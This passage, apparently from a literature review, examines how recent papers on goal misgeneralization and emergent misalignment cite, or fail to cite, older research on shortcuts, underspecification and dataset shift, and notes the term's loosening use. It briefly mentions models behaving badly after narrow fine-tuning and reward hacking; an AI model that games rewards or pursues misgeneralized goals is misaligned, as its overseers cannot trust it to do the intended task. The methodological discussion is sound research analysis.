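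This supports the distinction better than a longer list of citations would, but it doesn't give the reader the older field's account of how the bias might arise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a wide-ranging review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, cites both 2022 papers and the minimax regret paper. A reader who starts from any of these can reach the research on shortcuts or underspecification only by following a second set of citations.

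Research on emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in unrelated ones, also gives a short history of the subject. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites the two 2022 papers when it introduces "unintended misgeneralization", then goes straight to studies of fine-tuned language models. To readers who know the subject through such papers, research on unintended generalization appears to begin with video-game agents.

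### Whether citation practice is changing

Authors now seem less inclined to call the failure new. Dorn and colleagues described it as relatively new in 2023, but *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (March 2026) calls it a "well-researched" failure of out-of-distribution robustness. Marklund and colleagues also treat work on it as established, and discuss that work next to reward hacking. They criticize the CoinRun team for defining goal-directedness formally without specifying how low a reward must be to count as low.

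Wider use has also made the term looser. In the tree-based paper, an agent trains in a room where the goal is always in the top right corner, and the goal and a strip of lava are then moved. The paper reports that the agent "gets stuck" and presents this as goal misgeneralization. But the CoinRun team uses getting stuck as its standard example of a capability failure, so the case fits the term only if the agent was still competently heading for the old corner.

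Citations of the older field show no steady trend. Armstrong and colleagues cited several works on dataset shift in 2023, while the two 2024 papers cited few or none. In 2026, Brown and Young drew on several older lines of research, and Mishra and colleagues drew on none. Page limits do not explain the difference well, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek covered underspecification in a short workshop paper.

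Researchers seem to cite the older work when they use it. Armstrong and colleagues needed diversification for their method, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek needed the concept of underspecification to interpret their seeds. Nait El Barj and Sautory took their method from research on language-model feedback and cited that research at length. None of the seven papers explains why it cites some parts of the older field and not others, so this is an inference from how they use their sources.

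Seven papers are too few to establish a trend, and they are not fully independent. Krueger worked on the minimax regret paper, and its acknowledgments name Kirk, Langosco and Shah. The sample also leaves out researchers who studied the same behavior but called it a shortcut or a spurious correlation. They are the most likely to cite the older field, so the sample probably makes the two literatures look less connected than they are.
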